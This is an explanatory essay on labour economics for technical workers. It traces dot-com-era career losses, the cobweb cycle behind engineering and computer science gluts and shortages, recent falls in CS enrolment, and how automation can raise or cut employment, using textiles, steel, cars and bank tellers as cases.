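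Some of the departures would also have happened without a crash, because people change industries all the time. Neither newspaper reported how many technology workers leave in an ordinary four-year period, but the study's figures on arrivals suggest that this workforce was mobile. Nearly a third of the people in Californian technology in early 2000 had not been working in the state in 1995, and another quarter had been working there in other industries. These newcomers were more likely to leave after 2000. Michael Dardia, the study's main author, told the *Journal* that many people had joined the boom and "then went back whence they came". But some of those who had not been working in California in 1995 were presumably students then, with no earlier career to go back to.

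Pay depended heavily on whether people stayed in the industry. Thurm reported that those who stayed earned 11 per cent more in late 2003 than in early 2000, after inflation. Many of those who moved to other industries took pay cuts of 10 to 30 per cent. Semiconductor workers who went into health care earned 31 per cent less, and those who went into business services earned 38 per cent less.

These gaps overstate how much leaving the industry hurt workers' pay, because higher-skilled and better-paid workers were more likely to keep their technology jobs, and their pay might have grown faster anyway. A few of those who left also preferred their new lives. The *Mercury News* interviewed a former Hewlett-Packard executive who was self-employed, earning half as much, and had turned down an offer to go back.

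One in four technology workers was unemployed for at least three months at some point between 2000 and 2003, as were two in five of those who ended up in other industries. Help was scarce. A retraining programme in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley, took about 1,000 people a year, a quarter of those who applied.

### Young professionals who joined the boom in France

The Canadian and Californian records stop in 2003, which is too early to show what happened to careers. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers’ Earnings*, used French payroll records to follow people from their first full-time job until 2015, focusing on entrants aged 30 or under whose first job was managerial or professional. The share of these entrants who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17.5 per cent in 1996 to 31 per cent in 1999, then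 fell to 19 per cent by 2004. Older workers hardly moved into the sector, so the boom mainly drew in people at the start of their careers.

Hombert and Matray estimated a separate pay gap for each year with the equation

log(wage of person i in year t) = αₜ + βₜ × ICTᵢ + γₜ × Xᵢ + error

where ICTᵢ is 1 if the person's first job was in ICT and 0 otherwise, and Xᵢ stands for sex, age at entry, year of entry and type of occupation. The coefficient βₜ is roughly the percentage gap in year t between people who started in ICT and similar people who started elsewhere in the same year. ICTᵢ never changes, so someone who left the industry in 2002 still counts as an ICT starter in 2015.

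People who started in ICT between 1998 and 2001 had a pay premium of 4.6 per cent at entry. It disappeared within a few years of the crash and had become a shortfall of 6.2 per cent by 2015. Over the whole period, after discounting later income at 5 per cent a year, starting in ICT was associated with about €18,400, or 4.3 per cent, less in total earnings.

#### Selection, the bust or the skills themselves

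Three explanations are possible. The boom may have attracted weaker recruits, whose limitations became apparent only later. The crash may have lowered pay for everyone in ICT. Or the skills that people learned in ICT during the boom may have lost their value. A later draft, Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, has a simple model in which a cohort's relative pay is the sum of these three parts:

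relative pay = skills gained or lost since entry + ability of those who chose ICT + current demand for ICT workers

No single cohort can reveal which part is responsible, but a comparison of cohorts can.

| Started work | Pay gap at entry | Pay gap in 2015 | Chose ICT because of the boom? | Worked in ICT during the boom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | About zero | About −6% | No | Yes |
| 1998–2001 | +4.6% | −6.2% | Possibly | Yes |
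| 2003–05 | −2.2% | About zero | No | No |

People who started in 1994–96 chose ICT before anyone could have known that a boom was coming, yet they ended up just as far behind as the boom entrants. That is hard to explain if the problem was that the boom attracted weak recruits. Weak recruits would also have pulled down the bottom of the distribution most, but the shortfall in pay growth was about 10.5 per cent near the bottom and 12.1 per cent at the 75th percentile.

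Workers who entered ICT in 2003–05 started slightly behind their peers and caught up. This is evidence against the explanation that demand for ICT workers stayed low after the crash, because these workers should then have fallen behind too.

Layoffs, the other obvious explanation, account for very little of the pay shortfall. The boom entrants were 4.6 percentage points more likely than their peers in other sectors to move to a lower-paid job at another employer within four years. But Hombert and Matray split each person's pay growth into changes while working for the same employer and changes on moving to a new one, and found that 8.8 points of the 10.5-point shortfall arose while people stayed with the same employer. Those who were still with their first employer in 2015 had a shortfall of 8.3 points compared with workers in other sectors who had also stayed with theirs.

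The remaining explanation is that technical skills were losing value, which should have hurt people in technical jobs most. Consistent with this, engineers who started in ICT had a large shortfall, while managers who started there had no significant one. The shortfall was also larger for people whose first employer had a high proportion of engineers.

This is good evidence, but it is indirect, because Hombert and Matray never observed anyone's skills. Another possibility is that the boom produced too many engineers of about the same age, who then competed with one another for years. Hombert and Matray checked whether boom-era engineers were less likely to be promoted to management than later entrants, and found no difference. But a crowded age group could hold down pay without blocking promotions, and if engineers hired in 1995 were competing for the same jobs, their pay would have suffered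 too. The data also don't follow anyone who moved abroad, so they may be missing some of the most successful French engineers.

The finding has held up through several revisions. *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), the version published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, still attributes the losses to faster skill obsolescence and rejects selection and the bust as explanations. Hombert's summary of it still gives the long-run figure as 6 per cent. This version adds that, during the boom, investors put a disproportionate share of their funds into the companies whose workers later lost the most productivity. Easy financing therefore helped draw young people into the jobs where their skills would become obsolete fastest.

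This does not prove that the bubble itself made skills obsolete. Hombert and Matray acknowledged that rapid technical change could have caused both the investment boom and the obsolescence. If so, engineers' skills would still have become obsolete in a calmer market, but fewer engineers would have been affected.

### How quickly technical skills lose value

Job advertisements show more directly how skills change. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills that American employers asked for in nearly 23 million online advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it was common in 2019 but absent or at least twenty times rarer in 2007, and old if it was common in 2007 but absent or at least five times rarer in 2019.

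In 2019, 47 per cent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent in education and law. Python and machine learning were among the fastest-growing new skills. About 16 per cent of computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash or the Solaris operating system.

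Experience did not protect technical workers from this. Employers asked for new skills in about 41 per cent of computing and engineering advertisements, whether the job was for a beginner or someone with twelve years' experience. In other occupations the share was 29 per cent for beginners and 24 per cent for experienced staff.

Deming and Noray described the effect on pay as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a person's earnings in year t of a career are

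w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹

where w is the going rate in that line of work, H is what the person learned in education, a is how much they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that is new each year. Suppose two people both start with 100 units of skill and learn 8 more each year. One works in a slow-changing field where Δ is 2 per cent, and the other in a fast-changing field where Δ is 5 per cent and the going rate is 20 per cent higher. They start on 100 and 120. Ten years later the first earns about 147 and the second about 129, although both have learned the same amount.

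Actual earnings follow a milder version of this pattern. American graduates in computer science, engineering and business have their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they start work, and it shrinks quickly with age. Many leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gain experience. High scorers on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely by 40. In the model, fast learners leave because they gain more in fields where their knowledge accumulates. Deming and Noray still found that technical degrees pay off well in the long run, though less than starting salaries suggest.

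Their evidence makes the French result more believable, since it shows that technical skills turn over unusually fast. They also found a similar pattern during the computer revolution of the 1980s, so some of what happened to the dot-com generation probably happens to every generation of technical workers. But job advertisements only record what employers ask for, and a programmer who can learn Python in a few months doesn't lose a career when employers start asking for it.

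### Lost jobs and outdated skills

Keeping a job appears to have mattered a lot in the Canadian figures but little in the French ones. Most of this difference comes from which workers each study compared. Frenette compared laid-off technology workers with those who stayed, so a loss in the value of skills that affected everyone equally would not show up. Hombert and Matray compared everyone who started in ICT with people who started elsewhere, and heavy losses among a few workers have little effect on the average of such a large group. If the extra 4.6 per cent of workers who were pushed into lower-paid jobs each lost a fifth of their pay, the average would fall by only 0.9 per cent. That is close to the French result, in which layoffs explain at most 0.7 points of the 10.5-point shortfall.

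So a layoff probably did more harm to each person affected than obsolescence did, but obsolescence affected many more people. Losses also varied with the type of work. The largest Canadian losses were in technology factories, and the steepest Californian pay cuts were among semiconductor workers, whose industry never regained its jobs. The closure of workplaces that could use their skills may have hurt these people more than outdated knowledge did. The French sample excludes most such workers because it covers only people who began in managerial and professional jobs.

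Timing also explains part of the difference. In 2003, when the Canadian and Californian records end, French professionals who had started in ICT during the boom were earning about the same as their peers, so a study ending that year would have found no lasting harm. ICT employment in France recovered after 2005. People who had joined the sector after the crash caught up with their peers, but the relative pay of those who had joined during the boom kept falling.

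## Why have gluts of technical workers turned into shortages?

Gluts of technical workers have turned into shortages mainly because training takes years and students tend to choose subjects that lead to well-paid jobs at the time. When jobs are scarce, fewer people enrol, so there are too few graduates when employers start hiring again. The number of students starting computer science degrees at American departments that award doctorates halved between 2000 and 2007. More people from the classes of 2009 to 2011 went into computing jobs than had taken computer science degrees. Enrolment is now falling again, but a serious shortage will follow only if demand for these workers recovers.

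People often say there is a shortage when employers find hiring hard. In research on these markets, a shortage usually means that pay has risen above the level where it will eventually settle, and a glut means that pay has fallen below it. A market can therefore have a shortage in one sense but not the other. American policymakers worried about a shortage of engineers for decades after the Second World War, especially when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. But Kuehn and Salzman (2018) report in *The Engineering Labor Market* that economists who checked pay, employment and graduate numbers found little sign of one.

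### Engineers after the space race

In the 1960s, American employment in professional and technical occupations grew by 53 per cent, while total employment grew by 21 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of these workers were unemployed in April 1968. Growth almost stopped in 1970, and by March 1971 their unemployment rate was 3.4 per cent, the highest since records began in 1958.

Hall (1971), in *The Market for Professional and Technical Workers*, attributed unemployment among these workers to a recession, cuts in defence and space spending, and a growing supply of graduates. Their unemployment rate was normally about 0.31 times the national rate, and the ratio had stayed close to that in the recession of 1960–61. Hall used this ratio to estimate the effect of the new recession. The national rate in early 1971 was 5.9 per cent, so an ordinary recession would have put about 1.8 per cent of professional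 and technical workers out of work, but the actual figure was 3.2 per cent. By this method, which Hall called crude, the recession accounted for about 208,000 of the 362,000 unemployed, and other causes accounted for the remaining 154,000.

Slower growth in the supply of workers was part of the reason. The number of people available for this work had been growing by 4.4 per cent a year, or about 500,000 people, and employers had been hiring them all. Had that growth continued, there would have been 557,000 more workers than jobs by early 1971. Yet unemployment in these occupations had risen by only 217,000 since 1969. The rest had presumably retired, stayed out of the labour force or taken other jobs. Hall expected some aeronautical engineers, for example, to take jobs selling mutual funds.

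Hall's category also includes teachers and health workers, so it is weak evidence about engineers in particular. Time magazine reported during the cuts that the number of unemployed engineers had risen from 4,000 in 1969 to 29,000, or about 2.6 per cent of the profession. Aerospace companies had since laid off an estimated 16,000 more engineers and scientists. New defence contracts had fallen from a yearly rate of $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion.

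Defence engineers had trouble moving to civilian work. Some employers stated in job advertisements that aerospace experience was "not acceptable", because they thought people used to government contracts would ignore costs. One laid-off programmer had written software to control spy satellites and was not allowed to describe it. He phoned at least 100 companies and got two serious interviews.

Hall expected the glut to be short because demand would grow as the economy recovered, and supply would shrink because applications to engineering schools were already falling. It is hard to say exactly when the slump ended, but demand for electrical engineers was rising quickly by the late 1970s, so it lasted less than a decade. Many of the new jobs were in semiconductors and computers, and would not have suited every specialist in missile design. Neither Hall nor Time mentioned automation as a cause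 of the glut.

### Computing in the 1980s and early 1990s

Advances in semiconductors and microprocessors created the next boom, according to Hunt (2018), in *Does the Recent Increase in Computer Science Degrees Reflect Increased Demand?*, a paper for the US National Academies. Young graduates in computing jobs earned more each year from 1980 to 1985, and many more students chose to study computer science. The number of computer science degrees awarded each year nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, to more than 42,000, according to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008).

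More students trained in computing than the market needed. Young graduates' pay fell sharply for three years, and the number of computing degrees fell to around 25,000 a year in the 1990s. The share of graduates aged 22 to 26 who worked in computing declined for ten years and recovered only in the second half of the 1990s, even though computing's share of all American jobs kept growing over the same period. The bust therefore mostly hurt new entrants. It came from oversupply, and there is no sign that automation contributed.

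Established companies reduced their workforces around 1990. In Santa Clara County, unemployment rose from a low of 3.4 per cent in 1990 to 6.2 per cent in July 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dream of Striking It Rich Fading in Silicon Valley*. Apple announced it would cut a tenth of its workforce, and Hewlett-Packard and IBM shrank through early retirement and attrition.

A national recession, defence cuts, Japanese competition in chips and high local costs were partly to blame, but the newspaper put most weight on a change in what customers bought. Personal computers, and machines running the Unix operating system, were replacing larger and more expensive minicomputers and mainframes. New technology therefore did destroy jobs, such as those of minicomputer engineers, but it did so by reducing demand for the products they worked on rather than by automating their work.

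The recovery took about four years, until the Internet boom began in the mid-1990s. Few people expected it. According to the Los Angeles Times, most observers in 1991 agreed that a company like Apple could probably no longer get started, because venture capitalists wanted experienced managers and a new computer company needed $50 million.

### The cobweb cycle

In the mid-1970s the economist Richard Freeman proposed an explanation for these swings, now known as the cobweb cycle. It begins when demand for engineers rises suddenly, as it did with the founding of NASA in 1958. Universities cannot produce more engineers immediately, so employers compete for the existing ones and pay jumps. High pay attracts students, who graduate about four years later. There are then more engineers than employers want to hire at that pay, so pay falls and enrolment drops. Four years after that, graduates are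 scarce again. Freeman found that the market for physicists behaved this way in the 1960s, as Hunt recounts.

Engineering is prone to the cycle, according to Kuehn and Salzman, because the degree is long and follows a fixed curriculum, and because employers can't easily use other workers instead. A restaurant can fix a shortage of waiters faster because it can train new ones in a week.

The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains the cycle with a diagram of supply and demand. An invented example with simple numbers works the same way. Pay is in thousands of dollars and people are in thousands:

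engineers that employers want = 180 − pay

people willing to be engineers = 60 + 0.5 × pay

Supply and demand are equal when pay is $80,000 and there are 100,000 engineers. Now suppose employers want 30,000 more engineers at any given level of pay, so the demand equation becomes 210 − pay. The market will settle at pay of $100,000 and 110,000 engineers, but it takes a while to get there.

| Year | Engineers available | Pay | Engineers four years later |
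|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100,000 | $80,000 | 100,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | $110,000 | 115,000 |
| 4 | 115,000 | $95,000 | 107,500 |
| 8 | 107,500 | $102,500 | 111,250 |
| 12 | 111,250 | $98,750 | 109,375 |

In year 0 there are still only 100,000 engineers, and employers bid their pay up to $110,000. At that rate, 115,000 people want to be engineers. By year 4 they have all qualified, but employers will hire that many only at $95,000. The lower pay puts some students off, so by year 8 there are 107,500 engineers and pay rises to $102,500, an increase half the size of the earlier fall.

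In this example, engineers' pay is $10,000 above its long-run level, then $5,000 below, $2,500 above and $1,250 below. Each gap is half the last because the supply of engineers is half as sensitive to pay as employers' demand is. If supply were more sensitive than demand, the swings would grow.

Demand never falls in this example. Pay in the year 4 glut is still well above the original $80,000, but students who enrolled expecting $110,000 are disappointed. Real busts have usually been worse, because demand dropped just as the large classes were graduating.

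The example also makes the workforce adjust too quickly. New graduates are a small fraction of all engineers, so the total can fall only as fast as people retire or change careers. A real glut can therefore last longer than four years.

### Do students look ahead?

The cobweb cycle depends on students assuming that today's pay will last. A student who understood the cycle would enrol when others stayed away. If everyone in the example foresaw the long-run pay of $100,000, there would be 110,000 engineers in year 4, and pay would settle after one spike.

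Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested whether engineering students think ahead. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an early version of their model, which has four parts:

- Pay depends on the number of engineers and on things that shift demand, such as research spending.
- The number of new entrants depends on the career earnings they expect, on their prospects in other professions and on the number of entrants the year before.
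- The number of engineers equals last year's number, minus those who left, plus new entrants.
- Expected career earnings are the sum of expected pay in future years, with later years counting for less.

The result depends on how students form their expectations about pay. Ryoo and Rosen tried several possibilities, in which students looked at current pay alone (which produces a cobweb), past pay, estimated future pay, or a mixture of past and future pay. They concluded that students look ahead. In their model, other things being equal, fewer people start engineering when many students are already enrolled, because prospective students expect to graduate into a crowded job market.

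In the published version, *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment was "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects and that a model with forward-looking students fit the data reasonably well. If students already respond to expected demand, governments should subsidise extra training only when they can predict demand better than students can.

Economists who discussed the early version at a National Academies workshop noted that it omitted immigration. They also doubted that anyone could forecast turning points, which can be identified in the data only years later. A student can therefore look ahead sensibly and still be wrong about when a boom will end.

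Forward-looking students can also produce swings in the number of graduates, so these swings do not settle the question either. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, modelled the Canadian market for scientists and engineers. When students in the model forecast rationally, a one-time improvement in research funding first raises the number of science graduates. The number then stays below normal for a long time, because the extra graduates are still in the workforce and leave less room for new ones.

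For engineering, the evidence favours Ryoo and Rosen over the simplest cobweb. Computer science looks more like Freeman's account.

### Computer science after 2000

New computer science majors at doctorate-granting departments fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. Across all types of college, the share of new students who planned to take the subject fell by 70 per cent between 2000 and 2005.

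Degrees took much longer to fall. Nationally they were still rising in 2004, when American colleges awarded more than 57,000. Most of those graduates had chosen their subject around the height of the boom, and they started looking for work when technology employment was close to its lowest point. The association's article on its 2004 survey was titled *CS Bachelor’s Degree Production Grows in 2004; Poised for Decline* (2005). Degrees at the surveyed departments then fell by 43 per cent in three years.

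The number of new computer science majors in the US stopped falling in 2006 and rose slightly in 2007, and total enrolment also rose, according to *US CS New Majors, Enrollment Both Rise in 2007-2008* (*Computing Research News*, 2009). The surge that followed was far larger than the dot-com one. The average doctorate-granting department had 398 computer science majors at the 2001 peak, 192 in 2006 and 721 in 2015, according to the National Academies' *The Current Landscape of Computer Science Enrollments* (2018).

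Students' choices followed current pay closely. Bound and Morales (2018) found in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* that computer scientists' pay, relative to that of other graduates, rose by almost 20 per cent between 1995 and 2000, declined until 2006 and then began to rise again. Enrolment changed direction at almost the same time. Students who avoided computer science in 2005 and 2006 would have graduated, had they chosen it, into a market where computing employers were recruiting from other fields.

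That timing fits the cobweb model, but it doesn't prove that students were shortsighted. Those who avoided computing because they feared offshoring were looking ahead, even though that fear turned out to be mostly wrong.

#### A boom without a pay spike

Pay also does not fully explain the later surge. Between 1995 and 2000, computer scientists' median pay rose by 14.1 per cent relative to all graduates, and computer science's share of degrees rose by 44 per cent. Between 2008 and 2013, relative pay rose by 7.6 per cent and the share of degrees by 12.5 per cent. Bound and Morales suggested that the later students might have doubted how long the higher pay would last.

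Hunt found that inflation-adjusted hourly pay in computing occupations had been roughly flat since the early 2000s, with no recent increase. The two findings are compatible, because flat pay rises relative to other graduates' pay if theirs falls. Hunt also used a wider group of jobs, which included programmers and mathematicians.

If demand alone had caused the surge in degrees, pay should have risen first, as it did in the earlier booms. Hunt concluded that demand had grown moderately, and that more students also wanted to study computing for reasons other than pay. Engineering's share of degrees had grown by the same amount since 2008, so the same cause probably affected both subjects. The most likely cause is the recession of 2008–09. Technical graduates had suffered less than others in earlier recessions, so students may have chosen these subjects more for security than for pay.

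### Recruits from other fields and other countries

The basic cobweb has only one source of new workers, which is local students. Employers have two faster ones.

People who trained in other fields are one source of technical workers. According to figures from Bound and Morales, only about 24 per cent of computer scientists aged 23 to 29 in 2009–14 had computer science as their main degree, and about 40 per cent had a degree in some branch of computing. The others came from many fields, including electrical engineering, business, economics and mathematics. About 40 per cent of young people with computer science degrees, meanwhile, worked in other occupations.

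The flow of graduates between computer science and other fields changes direction with the market. In the booms of 1994–99 and 2009–11, more members of each graduating class worked as computer scientists than had computer science degrees. In the decade after the dot-com boom, fewer members of each class worked as computer scientists than had the degree. Hiring people from other fields makes shortages milder, but they may not be perfect substitutes for computer science graduates. Computer scientists with a computer science degree earned about 17 per cent more than those with a non-technical degree, either because of what they had learned or because employers gave them different jobs.

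The other source is immigration. Foreign workers, defined as those who arrived after age 22, made up 10.6 per cent of American computer scientists in 1994 and 26.8 per cent in 2015. Most graduates among them come on the H-1B visa, which ties a worker to a sponsoring employer. *Pathways to Permanence* puts the yearly limit at 65,000 visas for private employers, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers filed 236,000 petitions in 2016.

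The National Academies argue that immigration makes the cobweb cycle shorter and shallower because employers can recruit abroad within about a year. In the worked example, 10,000 foreign engineers arriving in the first year would bring pay straight to its long-run level of $100,000. Pay would not spike and attract too many students, so there would be no glut four years later. American engineers would also miss out on the extra $10,000 a year.

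Computer scientists' relative pay fell less after 2000 than in the 1980s and started to recover sooner, about five years after the bust. John Bound and co-authors attributed the milder swing partly to foreign recruitment. The foreign share of computer scientists grew in booms and stalled during the dot-com bust, when employers stopped using up the H-1B quota.

But this compares only two cycles, and they differed in other ways, including the technology that started them. The effect is also weaker once employers reach the visa limit, as they have in most years since the mid-1990s. In a boom, they then have to meet extra demand by hiring local graduates, people from other fields or workers in offices abroad.

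### Enrolment is falling again

The number of undergraduates studying computer science at American four-year colleges fell by 8.1 per cent in autumn 2025, from about 659,700 to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. The article also reports that Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that computing's share of course enrolment fell for the first time in about two decades, using records of more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 colleges.

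The fall has since steepened. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by another 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges in autumn 2026, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students. Total college enrolment barely changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew. Together, the two years of decline suggest that four-year colleges have lost about a fifth of their computing students since 2024.

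Degrees are lagging behind enrolment, as they did after 2000. The Computing Research Association's *Bachelor’s Programs* follows 83 mostly doctorate-granting departments and groups of departments.

| Computer science, 83 departments | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New majors | 23,712 | 20,664 | −12.9% |
| All students | 127,817 | 122,555 | −4.1% |
| Bachelor's degrees | about 28,600 | 32,266 | +12.8% |

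The 2025 degree total was a record, but the number of graduates has already started to fall at some universities. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 per cent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). MarketWatch (2026) reported that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

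Some students have moved to neighbouring subjects. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that the number of new bachelor's students rose by 1.2 per cent in 2025 when computer engineering and information degrees were included, though this broader comparison covers a different group of departments. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*, summarising a *Washington Post* report, also points to growth in data science. A data science graduate can do many of the same jobs as a computer science graduate, so the supply of technical workers may shrink by less than the computer science figures suggest.

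Students in unrelated subjects are also learning some computing. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student minoring in AI and a computer science department at Northwestern University that is hiring professors despite having fewer new majors. If employers run short of computer scientists, these students might fill some of the gap, but a few courses provide less training than a degree, and it is unclear how many of the students could do a developer's job.

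The supply of foreign technical workers seems to be shrinking. Total enrolment in computer science master's degrees, which many international students take, fell by about 26 per cent in 2025, and the Computing Research Association gives visa and immigration problems as one likely reason. Master's courses are short, so employers will notice this drop sooner than the fall in new undergraduates.

### What happens if demand recovers, and if it doesn't

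Students who started in autumn 2025 will mostly graduate in 2029. Until about 2028, employers will still choose from fairly large graduating classes while hiring fewer juniors. After that, whether there is a shortage depends on demand.

The earlier example also works in reverse. Suppose the market has settled at 110,000 engineers earning $100,000 each, and employers then want 30,000 fewer at any level of pay. Pay drops to $70,000, fewer students choose engineering, and four years later only 95,000 engineers are available.

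| Demand four years later | Pay in that year | Pay in the long run | Engineers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to its old level | $115,000 | $100,000 | 110,000 |
| Still down by 30,000 | $85,000 | $80,000 | 100,000 |
| Down by another 30,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | 90,000 |

If demand recovers, the glut turns into a severe shortage, because students have been leaving the field for four years. This is roughly what happened in computing in the 1990s. If demand keeps falling, pay falls too, even though there are fewer graduates. In practice employers avoid cutting pay, so much of the effect would instead be unemployment among new graduates.

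If demand stays where it is, pay still recovers from $70,000 to $85,000 because fewer people have trained. Graduates would find work more easily, and employers might complain of a shortage, but the occupation would have permanently lost 10,000 jobs. Rising starting salaries in 2029 or 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that technology employment had recovered, and the number of people in work would be a better guide.

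People who start training while others are staying away gain the most, whether demand recovers or just stops falling. Americans who enrolled near the 2024 peak have the worst timing, since most of them will be looking for work before the smaller classes graduate.

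## When machines take over tasks, what can bring demand for workers back?

Demand for workers can recover after automation if the product becomes so much cheaper that customers buy far more of it, if people spend the savings on other things, or if new kinds of work appear. American textile, steel and car makers added jobs for decades while their productivity grew rapidly, but later productivity gains reduced employment. In the forty years after the Second World War, new tasks in the US economy as a whole made up for the ones that machines took over, but in the next thirty years they did not.

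### Cheaper products and larger sales

The number of workers an industry needs equals its output divided by output per worker. When each worker produces more, the industry needs fewer people for the same output, but it can also charge less and sell more. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Bessen (2018), a researcher at Boston University, derived a simple rule in *AI and Jobs*:

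percentage change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage gain in productivity

If productivity rises by 1 per cent, the labour cost of each unit falls by about 1 per cent, and competition brings the price down by the same amount. Sales then grow by a percentage equal to the price elasticity of demand. But each unit takes about 1 per cent less work, so the percentage change in employment is roughly the elasticity minus one.

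Suppose an industry employs 100 people who each make 10 units a day, and it sells all 1,000 units for $12 each. A new tool raises each person's output by 20 per cent, to 12 units, and the price falls to $10.

| Elasticity | Change in jobs by the rule | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10% | 1,095 | 91 |
| 1 | 0% | 1,200 | 100 |
| 2 | +20% | 1,440 | 120 |

The rule is exact only for small changes, so the first row ends at 91 workers instead of 90. An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line because at that level customers spend the same total as before, and in this example all of that money goes to workers.

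That last assumption fails in most industries, where labour is only part of the cost. If labour is 30 per cent of the cost, the same gain lowers the price by only 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, sales grow by about 11 per cent and employment falls by about 8 per cent, rather than rising by 20 per cent as under the rule. The elasticity would have to be about 3.5 to keep employment level.

The rule also assumes that firms pass on the whole saving, but a firm with little competition could keep some of it as profit. It holds wages and customers' incomes constant, ignores imports, and assumes that the technology makes workers more productive without replacing them altogether.

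If those conditions hold, faster technical change is not in itself a bigger threat to jobs. Bessen pointed out that it speeds up job growth when demand is elastic and job losses when demand is inelastic.

### Why jobs in textiles, steel and cars rose and then fell

During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew (Bessen 2015, *Toil and Technology*). Over the century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, which suggests that the industry needed roughly three times as much labour at the end as at the start.

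Further productivity gains reduced employment. In 1958, American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry had more than 500,000. By 2011, the mills had 16,000 and the steel industry had 100,000. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributed most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

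Bessen estimated how the price elasticity of demand changed in each industry.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Under the simple rule, a 20 per cent productivity gain would have raised cotton textile employment by about 23 per cent in 1810 and cut it by almost 20 per cent in 1995.

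Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but hang cloth curtains only if cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore brings in many new purchases when the price is high and most uses are still too expensive, but few when the price is already low and people have nearly all the cloth they want.

A hypothetical cloth market shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Customers could use up to 1,000 yards a day, and the value of those uses is spread evenly between $0 and $10 a yard. Weavers earn $10 a day, and their pay is the only cost.

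| Yards per weaver | Price per yard | Yards sold | Elasticity | Weavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $8 | 200 | 4 | 160 |
| 2 | $5 | 500 | 1 | 250 |
| 5 | $2 | 800 | 0.25 | 160 |
| 10 | $1 | 900 | 0.11 | 90 |

Productivity rises in every row, while tastes stay the same. Employment peaks when the elasticity of demand reaches 1. Bessen proved that several other common distributions of the values also give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low prices.

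Other explanations fit the history less well. Faster productivity growth in manufacturing than in other sectors does not easily explain why manufacturing lost jobs. In the nineteenth century, productivity already grew faster in textiles and steel, at about 3 per cent a year, than in growing grain, at about 2.4 per cent, yet textiles and steel were gaining workers. People also spend a smaller share of their income on necessities such as cloth as they get richer, which might explain the later decline, but not why Americans bought so much more cloth in the nineteenth century. Prices also changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, US output per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

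Bessen's model accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation in demand per head in each industry, but almost any smooth curve will closely fit a quantity that grows steadily for a century. The model also leaves out competing products and the business cycle. The stronger evidence for it is that one simple mechanism explains both the rise and the fall of employment in three industries that peaked at very different times. However, Bessen estimated the elasticities with hindsight, so a mill owner in 1880 could not have used them to predict when Americans would have enough cloth.

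### Bank tellers before and after 2010

People who argue that automation need not destroy jobs often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of tellers' routine work, and between 1988 and 2004 the average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent, according to Bessen. Tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling financial products, which the machines could not do.

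Multiplying those two figures gives about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Nationally, teller numbers rose from about 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000, according to the economics blog Econlife (2015), which drew on Bessen's article. Total US employment grew much faster than teller employment, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

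Cash machines were probably not the only reason banks added branches. States and the federal government were also relaxing laws that had limited where banks could open them. According to the Richmond Fed (2025), the number of branches grew for nearly half a century before peaking in 2010, but cash machines became common only in the later part of that period.

After 2010 the trend reversed. The number of branches fell by roughly 20,000 from a peak of more than 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and expected slightly more in 2020. By 2025 there were 339,200, a fall of 39 per cent. In *Tellers*, the bureau projects another 13 per cent fall by 2035 and attributes the decline to online banking, fewer branches and machines that can do more of a teller's work. The number of tellers has fallen by a larger percentage than the number of branches, so each branch probably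 has fewer tellers.

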